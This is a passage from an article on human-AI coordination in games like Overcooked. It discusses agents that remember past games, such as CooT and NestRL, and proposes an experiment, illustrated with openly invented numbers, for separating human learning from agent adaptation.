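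The researchers found that individual skill had a similar effect in a volleyball game. Rallies between a person and a trained agent lasted longer than rallies between two people, because the agent reliably returned the ball. Neither kind of pair improved much over 30 points.

### Agents that remember earlier games

If the agent changes too, it is harder to tell who adapted. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that keeps its last five games with a partner in memory. They trained it on recordings of 36 simulated partners and their best responses. During training, it was given several games with one partner and had to predict what the best response to that partner would do next. Its network doesn't change during play, so all its adaptation comes from the games in memory.

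Thirty-six people played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. Only CooT remembered earlier games.

| Agent | Average score | Rating for adaptivity | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 ± 9.5 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 ± 5.1 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Behavior cloning | 51.0 ± 3.8 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 ± 5.2 | 2.2 | 5 |

Half of the participants preferred CooT, which is strong evidence that people liked playing with it. The evidence that it adapted to them is weaker. Its adaptivity rating was only slightly higher than MEP's, and if the ± figures are standard errors, its lead in score over MEP is about as large as the uncertainty. The scores are also averages over all eight games, so they don't show whether CooT's lead was small in the first game, when its memory was empty, and grew after that, as it should have if CooT adapted to people.

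With simulated partners, CooT improved over roughly the first 15 games. After a sudden switch to a new partner, it took at most six games to reach its usual score with that partner. People played only eight games with CooT, so the human test may have ended before it had finished adapting.

Comments from players can't settle the question either. One participant in Liang and colleagues' study noticed that the agent began putting onions on the counter after they did, and took this as a sign that it had learned from them. The agent may have learned the habit from its partner, or it may put onions on the counter whenever some are already there. To tell which, researchers could show it the same kitchen after games with a partner who never used the counter.

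When both players adapt, they can also repeatedly fail to coordinate, as two copying players did in the ten-round example of left and right. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for this situation in stages. Simulated partners first learn to adapt to simple programs that ignore them. The agent then trains with these adaptive partners, whose policies no longer change. In the test game, two cooks must agree on one of three salads without talking, and each must supply an ingredient.

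The researchers report that in a study with 25 people, agents trained this way succeeded more often than other agents and adapted within a series of games. The agents also learned to wait or take the initiative, depending on the partner. But the people were adapting during these games too, so improvement over a series alone can't show how much each side contributed.

Partners can also adapt within a single game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used four-minute games with people, partly to give its agent time to adapt. But each person played only one game with each agent, so the study can't show what either side would have carried over to a second game.

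### A design that would separate the explanations

An experiment could randomly assign each person to one of two versions of the same agent, one that remembers earlier games and one whose memory is reset after each game. Each person would play alone, play ten games with the assigned version, play one game with an unfamiliar agent, and then play alone again. The Counter Circuit kitchen would be suitable because solo scores are meaningful there and handovers are optional.

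The table gives invented results for such an experiment. Suppose that people new to the game also score 60 with the unfamiliar agent.

| Situation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with a partner who does nothing | 50 |
| First game with either version | 60 |
| First game with the unfamiliar agent, after ten with the frozen version | 75 |
| Tenth game with the frozen version | 90 |
| Tenth game with the remembering version | 110 |

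In the first game, the person adds only 10 points to what the agent could earn alone, so most of the score reflects the agent's individual skill. Practice at Overcooked accounts for 15 points (75 − 60) of the later improvement, since this gain carries over to an agent the person has never met. Getting to know the frozen agent accounts for another 15 (90 − 75), and the agent's memory adds 20 (110 − 90). Researchers who tested only the remembering version would find an improvement of 50 points and might credit all of it to the agent.

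The 20 points are a net effect, and the agent's own contribution could be larger, because people may make less effort to learn the habits of an agent that keeps changing to suit them. A third version of the agent could have ten games with somebody else in its memory. If it did as well as the version that had games with its current partner, the benefit would come from having data from more human play, not from adapting to the individual. This would be easy to test with CooT, since its memory is a list of recent games.

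To measure how predictable an agent is to humans, researchers could show people paused recordings and ask them to predict the agent's next task, once before their first game and again after their tenth. The researchers would compare these predictions with a simple rule that always names the agent's most common task. High accuracy before the first game would mean that the agent is easy to predict, and an increase by the tenth would mean that people are learning its habits.

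People could forecast the agent's moves in the same positions from human games that are used to test its human-likeness. Researchers could then see whether people foresee only the moves a person would make. If people learned to predict equally well the moves a person would be unlikely to make, the agent would be predictable without being human-like.

Researchers have already carried out several parts of this design, though mostly in separate studies.

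| Part of the design | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| Playing alone | Laidlaw and colleagues had people build alone in Minecraft. Simmons and colleagues plan solo rounds before and after play with agents. |
| Two versions of one agent, with and without memory of earlier games | No test with people seems to exist. Zhang and colleagues removed their agent's description of its partner, but each person played only two games with each version. |
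| First games compared with later ones | McDonald and Gonzalez followed people through 20 games with a fixed agent. |
| Switching to an unfamiliar agent to separate practice from familiarity | No test with people seems to exist. Wang, Chuang and colleagues switched simulated partners to test the agent. |
| Forecasts of the agent's next move | No test seems to exist in these games. Several studies collected ratings of predictability instead. |
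| Matching moves in the same situations | Researchers have done this in chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi, usually without live partners. |

The forecasts would be the easiest missing part to add, because people could make them from recordings in a few minutes. They would also help explain results like McDonald and Gonzalez's. If people had become better at predicting the self-play cook while the score stayed flat, it would show they were learning its habits as well as how to serve soup.
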